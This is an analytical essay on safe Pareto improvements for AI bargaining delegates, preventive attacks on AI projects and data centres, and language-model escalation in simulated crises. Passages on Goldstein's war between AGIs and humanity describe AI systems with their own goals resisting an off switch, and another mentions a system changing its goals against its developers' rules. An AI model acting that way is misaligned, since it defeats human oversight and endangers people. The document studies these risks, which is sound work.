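A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties' delegates bargain and leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the delegates would have bargained without the change. The parties therefore don't have to agree on a fair deal or predict who would have won. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes players who trust their delegates' skill but can jointly change the delegates' instructions.

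The best-known example is a surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016 while working at CLR. An owner makes its AI delegate care about something worthless, so that anyone who wants to threaten the owner will threaten the worthless thing instead.

Suppose a factory is worth 10 to its owner, and a threatener will destroy it unless the owner hands over 4. Destroying it would cost the threatener 1. The owner's delegate gives in 70 percent of the time and otherwise refuses, perhaps because it thinks the threat is a bluff. When it refuses, the threatener destroys the factory. On average, the owner loses 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, and the threatener gains 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5.

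Now suppose the owner builds the delegate to treat the loss of a worthless token, such as a digital file, exactly as it would treat the loss of the factory. Destroying the token lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.9, slightly less than destroying the factory would.

| What the threatener targets | Chance that the delegate gives in | Owner's average loss | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
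| The factory | 70% | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| The token | 70% | 2.8 | 2.53 |

The threatener does slightly better by threatening the token, and the owner loses much less. When the delegate refuses, the threatener destroys a worthless file instead of the factory.

This works only if the threatener believes that the delegate really cares about the token. Let q be the chance it gives the delegate of giving in to save the token. It prefers to threaten the token if

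4q − 0.9 × (1 − q) > 2.5,

which requires q to be above about 69.4 percent. A threatener that suspected even a small difference from the usual 70 percent would go back to threatening the factory. The owner can leave more room for doubt by making the token cheaper to destroy. If destroying it cost nothing, q would have to be above only 62.5 percent.

The delegate also must not give in too easily. Suppose it gave in to 90 percent of threats against the token, and a threatener had to spend 3 on preparations before any threat. Threatening the factory would bring in only 2.5, which would not cover the preparations. Threatening the token would bring in about 3.5, so an owner that nobody would otherwise have threatened would now be a target and lose 3.6 on average. An owner could face a similar problem if its delegate adopted a second token to protect the first, then a third to protect the second,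 and made each a little more attractive to threaten than the last.

Surrogate goals protect against destruction but not extortion, since the owner still loses whatever the delegate gives up. They could even encourage extortion, because deleting a worthless file may not carry the risk of arrest or retaliation that blowing up a factory does.

### Playing for tokens

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend this idea to whole games. In their version of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose to concede by itself, because it always gets more by swerving.

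Before playing, the players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and let the slips decide what they do. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they draw lots between crashing and both swerving, with a 5 in 12 chance of crashing. Each loses 2 on average instead of 9.

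Every payoff in the new game is half the old payoff, plus 2.5, so the players face the same incentives as before and should write on their slips the moves they would have made in the old game. Neither player does worse than in the old game for any pair of moves. But if the smaller penalty made a player more willing to dare, this would no longer be guaranteed.

These improvements aren't available in every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds on randomly generated games and found that letting players pay each other made improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did. Random games may not resemble international disputes, though, and two hostile governments may not trust each other to pay.

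### Agreeing on a less destructive fallback

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement takes effect only if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni and colleagues call it renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). In an example from CLR, two agents are negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands a 50 percent share for its own values, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both propose to fight for control without the device, which makes the conflict less destructive.

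Each agent might worry that a fallback makes the other more aggressive, much as insurance can make people careless. An agent that would have demanded 50 percent might demand 60 percent because it expects a milder fallback. If it then met an agent that had never accepted the fallback, the higher demand could cause a war. CLR therefore wants agents to show that the fallback hasn't raised their demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent would choose to take part. But the proof assumes that agents can verify what their rivals would have done in situations that never happened, which is much harder than checking what they did.

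### When a well-informed adviser does harm

Better information can also leave a defender worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which, it launches a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. The defender then gets an AI adviser that knows whether the defender is strong and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the adviser reveals this, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to (3 − 10) / 2 = −3.5.

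The adviser shares the defender's goals and makes no mistakes, but the harm arises because it can't commit to staying silent when the defender is strong. Private advice can cause similar harm. In another example, the attacker prepares for a better-informed defender, and the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2. These constructed games show that a government could make itself less safe by acquiring an honest and very capable adviser if its rival knew about the adviser, but they don't show how often this would happen.

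Mattsson and colleagues also prove that, in a broad class of games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an AI system can't give public advice that fully helps a defender without also helping an equally capable attacker. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, how to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they asked what a coworker might do to make them unhappy, it listed tactics that a bully could use.

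### Trying these ideas with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) begins to apply surrogate goals to agents built on large language models. In the paper's example, the owner makes an agent care about preventing someone from burning money. A rival can then threaten to burn money instead of threatening something the owner values. The formal theory assumes the agent will treat the two threats alike, so a practical test has to compare its responses to both. The test should use matched demands and check that the new goal hasn't changed how the agent behaves when nobody is threatening it.

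CLR also plans to test whether language models make irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. It would start with ordinary conversations and move on to simulated negotiations, including a version of the board game *Diplomacy*. Its researchers have so far found models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. They describe this evidence as anecdotal. It is also weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real negotiation, since an agent can follow a good bargaining rule without being able to explain it.

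### Could AI systems solve this themselves?

CLR thinks capable systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help from researchers, since everyone benefits from them. But it worries that people or early AI systems could rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its goals without human approval, which would usually be a sensible precaution. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could add an exception in advance, although a badly written one might let a disobedient system change its goals for other reasons.

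This makes the case for CLR's work narrower than Torges's argument suggests. Most of the benefit would come from keeping options open until AI systems can reason well about commitments. Waiting for better systems will be enough if they arrive before anyone makes a dangerous commitment, but not if a crisis comes first.

A more serious difficulty is that rivals may be unable to verify the necessary commitments. A government could show its rival a delegate with a surrogate goal, then retrain it or send a different one to the negotiation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards. A rival can more easily check whether a government made a promised payment than whether its AI system truly had the surrogate goal.

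Teaching AI systems to make firmer promises of peace may also teach them to make firmer threats, which could make extortion more common. Suppose a threatener gains 4 if its target gives in and loses 3 if it has to carry out the threat. If 40 percent of targets give in, a threat is worth 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2 on average, so nobody makes one. If more convincing commitments raise the share to 60 percent, a threat is worth 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, so threateners make threats and carry out 40 percent of them. If every target gave in, extortion would be common, but no threats would be carried out. As Clifton and colleagues warn, a partial improvement in credibility can therefore do more damage than either no improvement or a complete one.

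### War between AI systems and people

CLR's central concern is conflict between systems that do what their owners want. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AGIs that have their own goals and compete with humanity for resources. He defines AGI as AI that can replace human labour across much of the economy. He assumes that these systems have roughly as much power as people, because much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. They wouldn't need their own state to go to war, since they could fight a civil war within existing countries.

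Goldstein argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between people and AI systems. Nobody has fought such a war, and scores on AI tests are little help in predicting who would win. Some people might also refuse to believe that AI systems could act as independent parties, and so see no reason to negotiate with them. AI systems could become more powerful quickly, which would give people a reason to attack early. Compromise would be particularly hard when the dispute was about power itself, because the concessions would change how strong each side was. For example, AI systems would become somewhat stronger if people let them improve themselves a little, and weaker at once if they accepted an off switch.

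If a war did start, it might also be harder to limit. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AI systems might have no civilians or territory, and their data centres might be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Without shared customs or past wars to guide them, the two sides may not be that confident.

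His remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow, and property rights that would let AI systems profit from trade. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. Some of these proposals conflict with others. A separate territory might give AI systems something to lose, but it would also help them act together, and he elsewhere suggests preventing that. Limits on growth might remove humanity's reason to attack early, but they would give AI systems that wanted to improve themselves a new reason to fight.

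## Would a government attack to stop a rival's AI?

Most proposals for preventing a war over AI make some assumption about how readily governments would attack a rival's project. MAIM works only if rivals are willing to carry out sabotage, and restraint is worthwhile only if a rival might otherwise strike. The case for a long American lead depends on the opposite assumption, that a rival would do nothing as the gap grew. The bargaining model shows when an attack would be rational, but it can't by itself show how close real governments are to attacking. Changing a single assumption in the worked example moved the threshold from about one in three to about 94 percent.

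In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states, without predicting whether AGI will arrive soon. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. After working through three scenarios, they judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a government would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

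### What a government would weigh

Their framework has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them in his newsletter (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*).

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. The lead's expected duration matters because a government can wait out a disadvantage that it expects to end within two years, but not one that it thinks is permanent.

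An attack also has to work, and it may delay the rival's project without stopping it. A year's delay helps a government that is a year behind and catching up. It helps a government that is falling further behind much less, because that government will face the same threat again and the rival will be better prepared for the next attack.

An attacker risks losing forces, suffering damage from retaliation, and seeing a limited strike grow into a general war. These risks vary greatly with the target. An attacker may lose only a few aircraft when bombing a weak country's only research site, but a nuclear power could respond by destroying the attacker's cities.

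A government has more reason to attack now if it expects to fight its rival eventually or face extreme demands from it. If a war today would do 10 units of harm and a later one would do 20, a 20 percent chance of the later war makes the expected harm of waiting 4, so waiting is better. If the chance is 80 percent, the expected harm of waiting is 16, and fighting now looks better. Diplomacy that makes a later war seem less likely can therefore lower the risk of attack without changing the technology.

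A rough calculation shows how the variables combine. Suppose that being at a rival's mercy and fighting a general war would each do a government 100 units of harm. A sceptical government sees a 20 percent chance that a rival's AI project will bring such dominance, and a 50 percent chance that the rival would abuse it, so waiting does 10 units of harm on average. A convinced government puts both chances at 90 percent. A missile strike has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project, does 2 units of direct harm to the attacker, and carries a 10 percent risk of general war. A cyberattack has only a 20 percent chance of stopping the project, but it does 0.5 units of direct harm and carries a 1 percent risk of war.

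| What the government believes | Expected harm from waiting | Net gain from a missile strike | Net gain from a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is sceptical about AGI | 10 | −6 | 0.5 |
| It is convinced | 81 | 36.6 | 14.7 |
| It is convinced, but thinks even a successful attack would avert only half the harm | 81 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| It is convinced, but thinks a missile strike has a 50 percent chance of causing a general war | 81 | −3.4 | 14.7 |

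The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for many other values. Belief in AGI isn't enough to make bombing attractive against a rival that might well respond with nuclear weapons. But a cyberattack can be worth trying even for a government that has serious doubts about AGI.

This is probably why Burdette and Demelash can take the danger seriously and still call war unlikely. In a passage Clark quotes, they say leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they hold both of two beliefs. The first is that AGI would irrevocably leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them. The second is that force could prevent this without starting a general war that ended just as badly. Leaders frightened enough to hold the first belief will often struggle to accept the second, because a rival with that much at stake is likely to hit back.

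### How far does Delaney disagree?

Delaney sees a significant risk that a race to superintelligence leads to an attack. He puts the first two steps of his estimate for MAIM at 70 and 60 percent, which implies a 42 percent chance that China will fear a sole American superintelligence and delay American AI by at least six months. That chance seems far from "low".

But Burdette and Demelash were judging the likelihood of war, while Delaney's 42 percent would also count a cyberattack that ruined months of work and killed nobody. His figure would imply about a 4 percent chance of war if one act of interference in ten led to war, which many people would call low, and 21 percent if half did. The more important disagreement may therefore be about how often sabotage escalates, and neither estimate includes a figure for that.

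They also consider different technologies. Delaney writes about a system that exceeds people in every strategically important field. Burdette and Demelash's definition includes AI that only matches people, which might change the balance of power much less. The two judgements could both be right if human-level AI is unlikely to provoke a war and superintelligence is much more likely to.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which summarizes another study of preventive action, adds that not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, since the worst case is so bad. The same uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The table suggests that uncertainty is more likely to discourage missile strikes and encourage cyberattacks, because a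 less risky attack needs less certainty to justify it.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

MAIM is mainly about a state that is behind attacking the leader. Burdette and Demelash's comparison suggests that the leader is the more likely attacker once it has AGI and a rival is about to get it too.

A country may be more willing to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This is plausible because leaders who already have AGI know what it can do and no longer have to rely on a forecast. AGI may also have given their country better cyberweapons or defences, which would reduce its losses from an attack and make success more likely. And its target is by definition behind in AI. A country trying to prevent a monopoly has none of these advantages, and it has to attack a rival that may soon be much stronger.

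The leader also has less to fear, which makes an attack less likely. If AGI brings a lasting advantage, the leader may stay ahead even after its rival has AGI, and it can slow the rival by cutting off its chip supply instead of bombing it. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which the United States let end without attacking the Soviet Union. This is only modest evidence about what a government with AGI would do, because it was one decision by a country that had just fought a world war and had few bombs at first.

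If followers expect the leader to attack them, they have an extra reason to strike before the leader gets AGI. To reassure them, the leader would have to convince them both that it wouldn't misuse a finished system and that it would let them catch up. A government that thinks its safety depends on being ahead would be much less comfortable making the second promise.

### The record with nuclear programmes

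Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel, because a government that fears a rival's bomb also has to act before the rival finishes it. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. This was more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

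American leaders would see at least the last two conditions in China. Chinese leaders would see the United States as a rival that China fought in Korea more than 70 years ago, but not as a dictatorship. The pattern comes from nuclear programmes, most of them in much weaker countries, and may not carry over to AI. If it does, an American attack on a Chinese project would be somewhat more likely than the reverse.

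In 1981, the case for attacking Iraq looked strong to the Israeli government on all four variables. Israeli leaders believed that a nuclear-armed Iraq could threaten their country's existence. A single French-built reactor, Osirak, seemed central to the danger. An attack also seemed unlikely to do Israel much harm, and Iraq was already at war with Iran. In June, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating, and all of the aircraft returned.

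The results were less clear. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the raid destroyed the reactor but strengthened Iraq's wish for nuclear weapons and prompted it to begin a secret weapons programme where none had existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical path, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

The United States, by contrast, decided not to attack China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) describe the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. The programme alarmed President Kennedy enough that his officials studied air strikes and sabotage. In 1963 his envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about it but got no encouragement. According to a later State Department study, a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power,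 and an attack might miss hidden facilities and delay the programme by only a few years. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

Kennedy's officials and the State Department study looked at the same programme but disagreed mainly about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. This is encouraging because a government had time to revise a frightening forecast before acting on it. In 1969 Soviet officials also raised the possibility of attacking Chinese nuclear sites, and they too held back. China had a small number of nuclear weapons by then, so this case is closer to today's rivalry between the United States and China than Osirak is.

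*Offense, defense, and preventive attack after World War II* raises the similar puzzle of why the United States attacked Iraq but only considered attacking North Korea. Part of the reason is probably that North Korea could retaliate against Seoul. Fear of a weapons programme can lead a government to consider an attack, but whether it attacks seems to depend heavily on how the target could retaliate.

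Past wars suggest that a government is also more likely to attack if it expects a quick victory. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines twelve shifts in power among great powers between 1860 and 1945. It argues that war is likely when the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which seeks a fast win by throwing the enemy off balance, and that the shift passes peacefully when the state has only an attrition strategy, which wears the enemy down slowly. The theory fits most of the twelve cases, but the sample is small and no state in it had to fear nuclear retaliation until the very end of the period. A plan to disable a rival's AI in one night of cyberattacks would look like a manoeuvre strategy, and generals' belief in such a plan might add more to the risk of war than the AI itself.

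### When the attacker can't be sure

Governments have also attacked to stop weapons programmes that didn't exist. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how this can be rational, using the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as its main case.

The argument starts with a state that can choose whether to build a weapon that would shift the balance of power. If its rival could see that choice perfectly, the state would know that building the weapon meant being attacked, so it wouldn't build it and there would be no war. If the rival might not notice in time, the state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. The rival knows this, and may attack on ambiguous evidence.

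Their most surprising result is that more effective attacks are more likely to hit an innocent state. A state that fears a cheap and reliable attack will usually decide not to build the weapon, so a larger share of the states that still look suspicious will be ones that aren't building it.

AI makes this argument more worrying in two ways. First, AI capabilities are so hard to observe that the evidence about a rival's AI will usually be ambiguous. Second, the threat of attack may not discourage the work that causes the alarm. A country can give up a weapons programme and lose little else, but companies build large AI systems to sell them, and no government would give up that income just to look harmless. A rival could therefore face many commercial projects that look like bids for dominance.

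### How AI differs as a target

The differences between nuclear and AI projects matter most for the question of whether an attack would work.

| | Nuclear weapons programme | Advanced AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest part to replace | The plants that make plutonium or enriched uranium | Large numbers of specialised chips |
| What survives an attack | Knowledge and hidden equipment | Knowledge, chips elsewhere and copies of the model |
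| Clearest sign of success | A test explosion | None that outsiders can be sure of seeing |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medical research | Products used across the economy |

The timing of an attack is especially important for AI. Before a model is finished, destroying the data centre that trains it could set its owner back by months. Afterwards, the owner can keep copies of the model in many places, so an attacker would have to destroy enough chips to stop the owner from using it. A government that fears a rival's AGI therefore has a reason to attack early, when it has the least evidence that the project is dangerous.

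An attack to preserve a monopoly has the same difficulty. Once a second country has a working system, bombing one building won't take it away. The leading country would have to attack while its rival was still training the system, or be ready to attack the rival's computing power repeatedly.

A government's choice of target would also depend on how it thinks AI advances. If progress depends on a few enormous data centres, an attacker has only a few targets to consider. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest campuses to become high-value targets. They also think new data centre hubs could change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. Hubs outside the great powers' territory might be the most tempting targets, because an attacker could do some damage to a rival's AI without striking its homeland.

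### The data centres hit in 2026

Iran has already attacked data centres. In March 2026 its drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain, according to Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*. She calls these the first deliberate physical attacks on privately owned data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then listed dozens of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies as targets.

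Balents describes the strikes as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which had begun in February. They were not an attempt to stop the United States from building AGI. Iran was already at war and was hitting American interests within its reach, so the strikes provide almost no evidence about whether a country at peace would start a war over AI.

Drones can reach a commercial data centre, and a government under attack may treat the companies that own it as part of the enemy's war effort. *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures* notes that data centres increasingly hold military as well as civilian data, which makes them more attractive targets. Some countries are considering smaller, scattered sites in response. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) also recommends spreading data centres out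 and treating them as critical infrastructure.

The strikes may also have made future ones easier. Bombing a data centre in 2025 would have been new, and the rival would have had to guess what the attack meant. If such attacks become a normal part of war, leaders may see them as a moderate step. That would be a mistake if the rival thought the data centre was essential to its survival.

### What players chose in RAND's exercises

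No government has yet had to decide whether to attack an AGI project, so researchers have used simulations. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports running hundreds of them for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In these "Day After" exercises, players discuss a crisis with a simulated national security adviser and recommend what the American president should do.

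*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed what it regards as the threshold for AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

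The players often recommended investing more money and relaxing energy regulations, which would help American companies go faster. Some also wanted to give the companies access to sensitive or classified data. The players spent much of their time discussing whether the technical claims were true and how the government could find out. They also debated whether getting to AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

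Their answers to that last question shaped what else they were willing to do. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

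The pattern fits Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about AGI drive the danger. But it is weak confirmation, because both studies come from RAND and the scenario was designed to make players argue about these beliefs. All six runs also used the same scenario, which makes them weaker evidence than six independent crises would be. The players were advising an American president, so their choices are little evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if the Americans were about to win. Girven, writing about the exercises for RAND, calls the policy field "still largely speculative".

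The finding about how the players reached decisions may apply to real governments better than the choices they made. Like the players, real officials would have to judge technical claims quickly, and those who saw the greatest danger would have the most reason to cut short the checks that might prove them wrong. In 1964 the American government had years to study the Chinese bomb, but the players in Two Moonshots had a 12-month deadline that might itself have been false.

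### Is progress sudden enough to alarm a rival?

Whether real leaders face such a deadline depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. A share of work done is a poor guide to this. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast as people, while the rest continues at the old pace, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f / s).

If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even a much faster AI couldn't make it more than five times as fast. An announcement that AI does most of a laboratory's work could therefore alarm a rival more than it should. But if the laboratory then automated the remaining tasks, its research could speed up abruptly, with little warning.

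A modest speed-up in the leader's research would leave a rival years to adjust. Suppose the rival is six months behind and keeps working at its old pace. If the leader's research goes 1.5 times as fast as before, the gap will take three years to reach two years' worth of progress. If it goes three times as fast, the gap will take nine months to grow that large. A rival that uses similar tools, or copies the leader's, will fall behind more slowly in both cases.

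Even the people doing the work can misjudge how much AI speeds it up, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less evidence to go on. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is no guide to the speed-up in 2026, but it does suggest caution about estimates based on what developers report.

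In a July 2026 statement on pacing, AI company employees warned that AI progress could suddenly accelerate. Their warning, which foreign leaders can also read, is evidence that experts fear such an acceleration, but it doesn't measure how likely one is.

Faster research also doesn't automatically bring military power. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantages of getting AGI first are uncertain and easy to exaggerate. Armed forces adapt to what their enemies do, and a country with AGI would still face many of the obstacles that make decisive victory over a great power hard today. If policymakers accept this, they have less reason to race in secret or to attack. Faster research is most likely to bring military power through cyberweapons, since a country can use them without building anything physical.

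Clark asks whether people who advise governments should tell leaders how powerful AI may become or mostly avoid the subject, given that leaders who believe in AGI are more likely to attack. Saying little seems riskier, because AI companies make large claims in public anyway, and a leader who first hears about this in an intelligence briefing will have less time to discover doubts like those of Perry World House.

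### What would settle the question

Evidence of what leaders believe would do the most to narrow the disagreement over whether a government would attack. If Chinese or American military planners began treating a rival's AGI as a threat to national survival, and prepared specific options against its data centres, Burdette and Demelash's low estimate would be harder to defend. If they continued to treat AI mainly as a way to improve existing forces, Delaney's 70 percent estimate for the first step would look too high.

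Independent measurements of how much AI speeds up research would show whether rivals have months or years to respond. The measurements should compare whole research projects with and without AI, because even if coding gets faster, other work may still limit the pace. Governments would also need to know how soon the results reach the armed forces. If a laboratory doubled its pace every few months but military systems changed slowly, a rival would have less reason to attack than the research figures alone suggest.

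Companies could find out how much an attack would delay an AI project by switching off a major data centre without warning their engineers and timing the project's recovery. Recovery within days would weaken the case for missile strikes or sabotage. A delay of many months would make an attack more tempting, so a company that got this result would be wise to fix the weakness before others learned of it.

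The hardest thing to measure will be how likely sabotage is to lead to war. The first time a government publicly accuses another of damaging its AI research, the accuser's response will be better evidence of the danger than any simulation so far. If it repairs the damage and retaliates with similar sabotage, Delaney could be right about interference, and Burdette and Demelash could also be right about war.

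## Do AI systems make crises harder to control?

Two rivals could stumble into a war, although Karl Mueller assumes that leaders start wars by choice. They might misread an accident, answer each other's moves and reach a point where neither feels able to back down. Governments usually avoid this by taking time to find out what happened and to explain themselves. AI could interfere with that in three ways. AI advisers might recommend more forceful action than officials would otherwise choose. Armed forces might act on an AI system's mistake before anyone has time to correct it. And AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, might do damage abroad that no government ordered and nobody can explain at first.

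Researchers have studied AI advice mostly through simulated crises. The evidence about hurried decisions and unexplained incidents comes mainly from real events in 2026.

### Advice that favours escalation

Much of this research builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In that study, language models ran imaginary countries and played against one another. All the models tested escalated to some degree, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In Kenneth Payne's 2026 simulations, models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain them, and none chose to give way completely.

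People also escalate in war games, so these results need a human comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly in the details.

It is hard to tell why a model escalated in a long game, so Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a single question instead. Each prompt told the model that it led a nuclear-armed power, described a plan for military action, and asked for a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). He wrote five scenarios that resemble recent conflicts and varied seven facts in each, such as whether a quick victory was likely. Each fact had two settings, so each scenario had 128 versions, for a total of 640. He put each version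 to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 100 times, for 64,000 answers.

The model's average willingness score was about 35, and roughly a fifth of its answers were above 50. Scores were highest for defending a partner country against invasion and lowest for seizing a breakaway island. Strong public support for war raised the score by about 26 points, and a good chance of victory raised it by about 23. Of the four negative consequences, international condemnation lowered the score the most, by about 9 points, and heavy civilian deaths lowered it the least, by about 6. Together, the four lowered it by about 29 points, not enough to offset strong public support and likely victory.

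Together, the costs also lowered the score more when public support for the war was high (by about 39 points) than when it was low (by about 18). Chupilkin contrasts this with the common view that popular leaders can ignore casualties. But he also suggests a simpler explanation, that low support had already lowered the scores so much that the costs had little room to lower them further.

He then tested four more models on one scenario, an invasion to restore a sphere of influence. The table shows each model's average score and how three of the facts changed it.

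| Model | Average score | Victory is likely | Public support is high | Window of opportunity is closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.7 | +24.9 | +26.4 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +3.9 | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | −7.7 | +18.7 | +19.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +9.4 | +13.5 | +1.8 |

Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent, and public support did raise every model's score. But I put more weight on the differences than he does, because the averages range from 2 to 39 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less willing to invade when victory was likely.

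A defence ministry that switched from one of these models to another could get very different advice from the same facts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also responded strongly to a closing window of opportunity, the motive behind a preventive attack. All five models are now out of date, so their scores don't show what current systems would recommend.

The experiment has no human comparison either, and a score of 35 does not mean a 35 percent chance of war. Real officers are also more likely to ask an AI system to summarise intelligence or compare options than to ask whether to invade. Writing in War on the Rocks, Lonergan (2026) warns that AI tools used in these ways could push leaders towards more forceful options, and cites research in which some models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tended towards nuclear use in simulated crises.

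How much a biased AI adviser matters depends on how often leaders follow it. Suppose officials would escalate in 20 percent of crises and an AI system recommends escalating in 40 percent. If leaders adopt the system's recommendation one time in ten and otherwise follow their officials, they escalate in 22 percent of crises. If they adopt it half the time, they escalate in 30 percent. War games between models can't measure this effect, but researchers could measure it by giving some teams of officers an AI adviser, giving others none, and comparing what the teams decide.

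### Decisions too fast to correct

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The analyst had given the chatbot classified intercepts and details from the ship's manifest, then used AI again to write up the findings. One of CNN's four sources said the report "almost started a war". The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts the episode from CNN's reporting.

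That may overstate the danger, since boarding a merchant ship might not have led to fighting. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* adds that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. But the case is useful because people made every decision in it. The chatbot's mistake reached armed forces before anyone had checked it properly, but the chatbot did not recommend an attack or give an order.

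Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pushing analysts to produce reports faster. That could be dangerous even if AI made analysts more accurate. Suppose analysts write 100 reports a month, 2 percent contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors. One error gets through every five months. AI then lets the analysts write 400 reports a month and halves the error rate, but the reviewers have less time for each report and catch only 60 percent of the errors. Now 1.6 errors get through every month, eight times as many as before.

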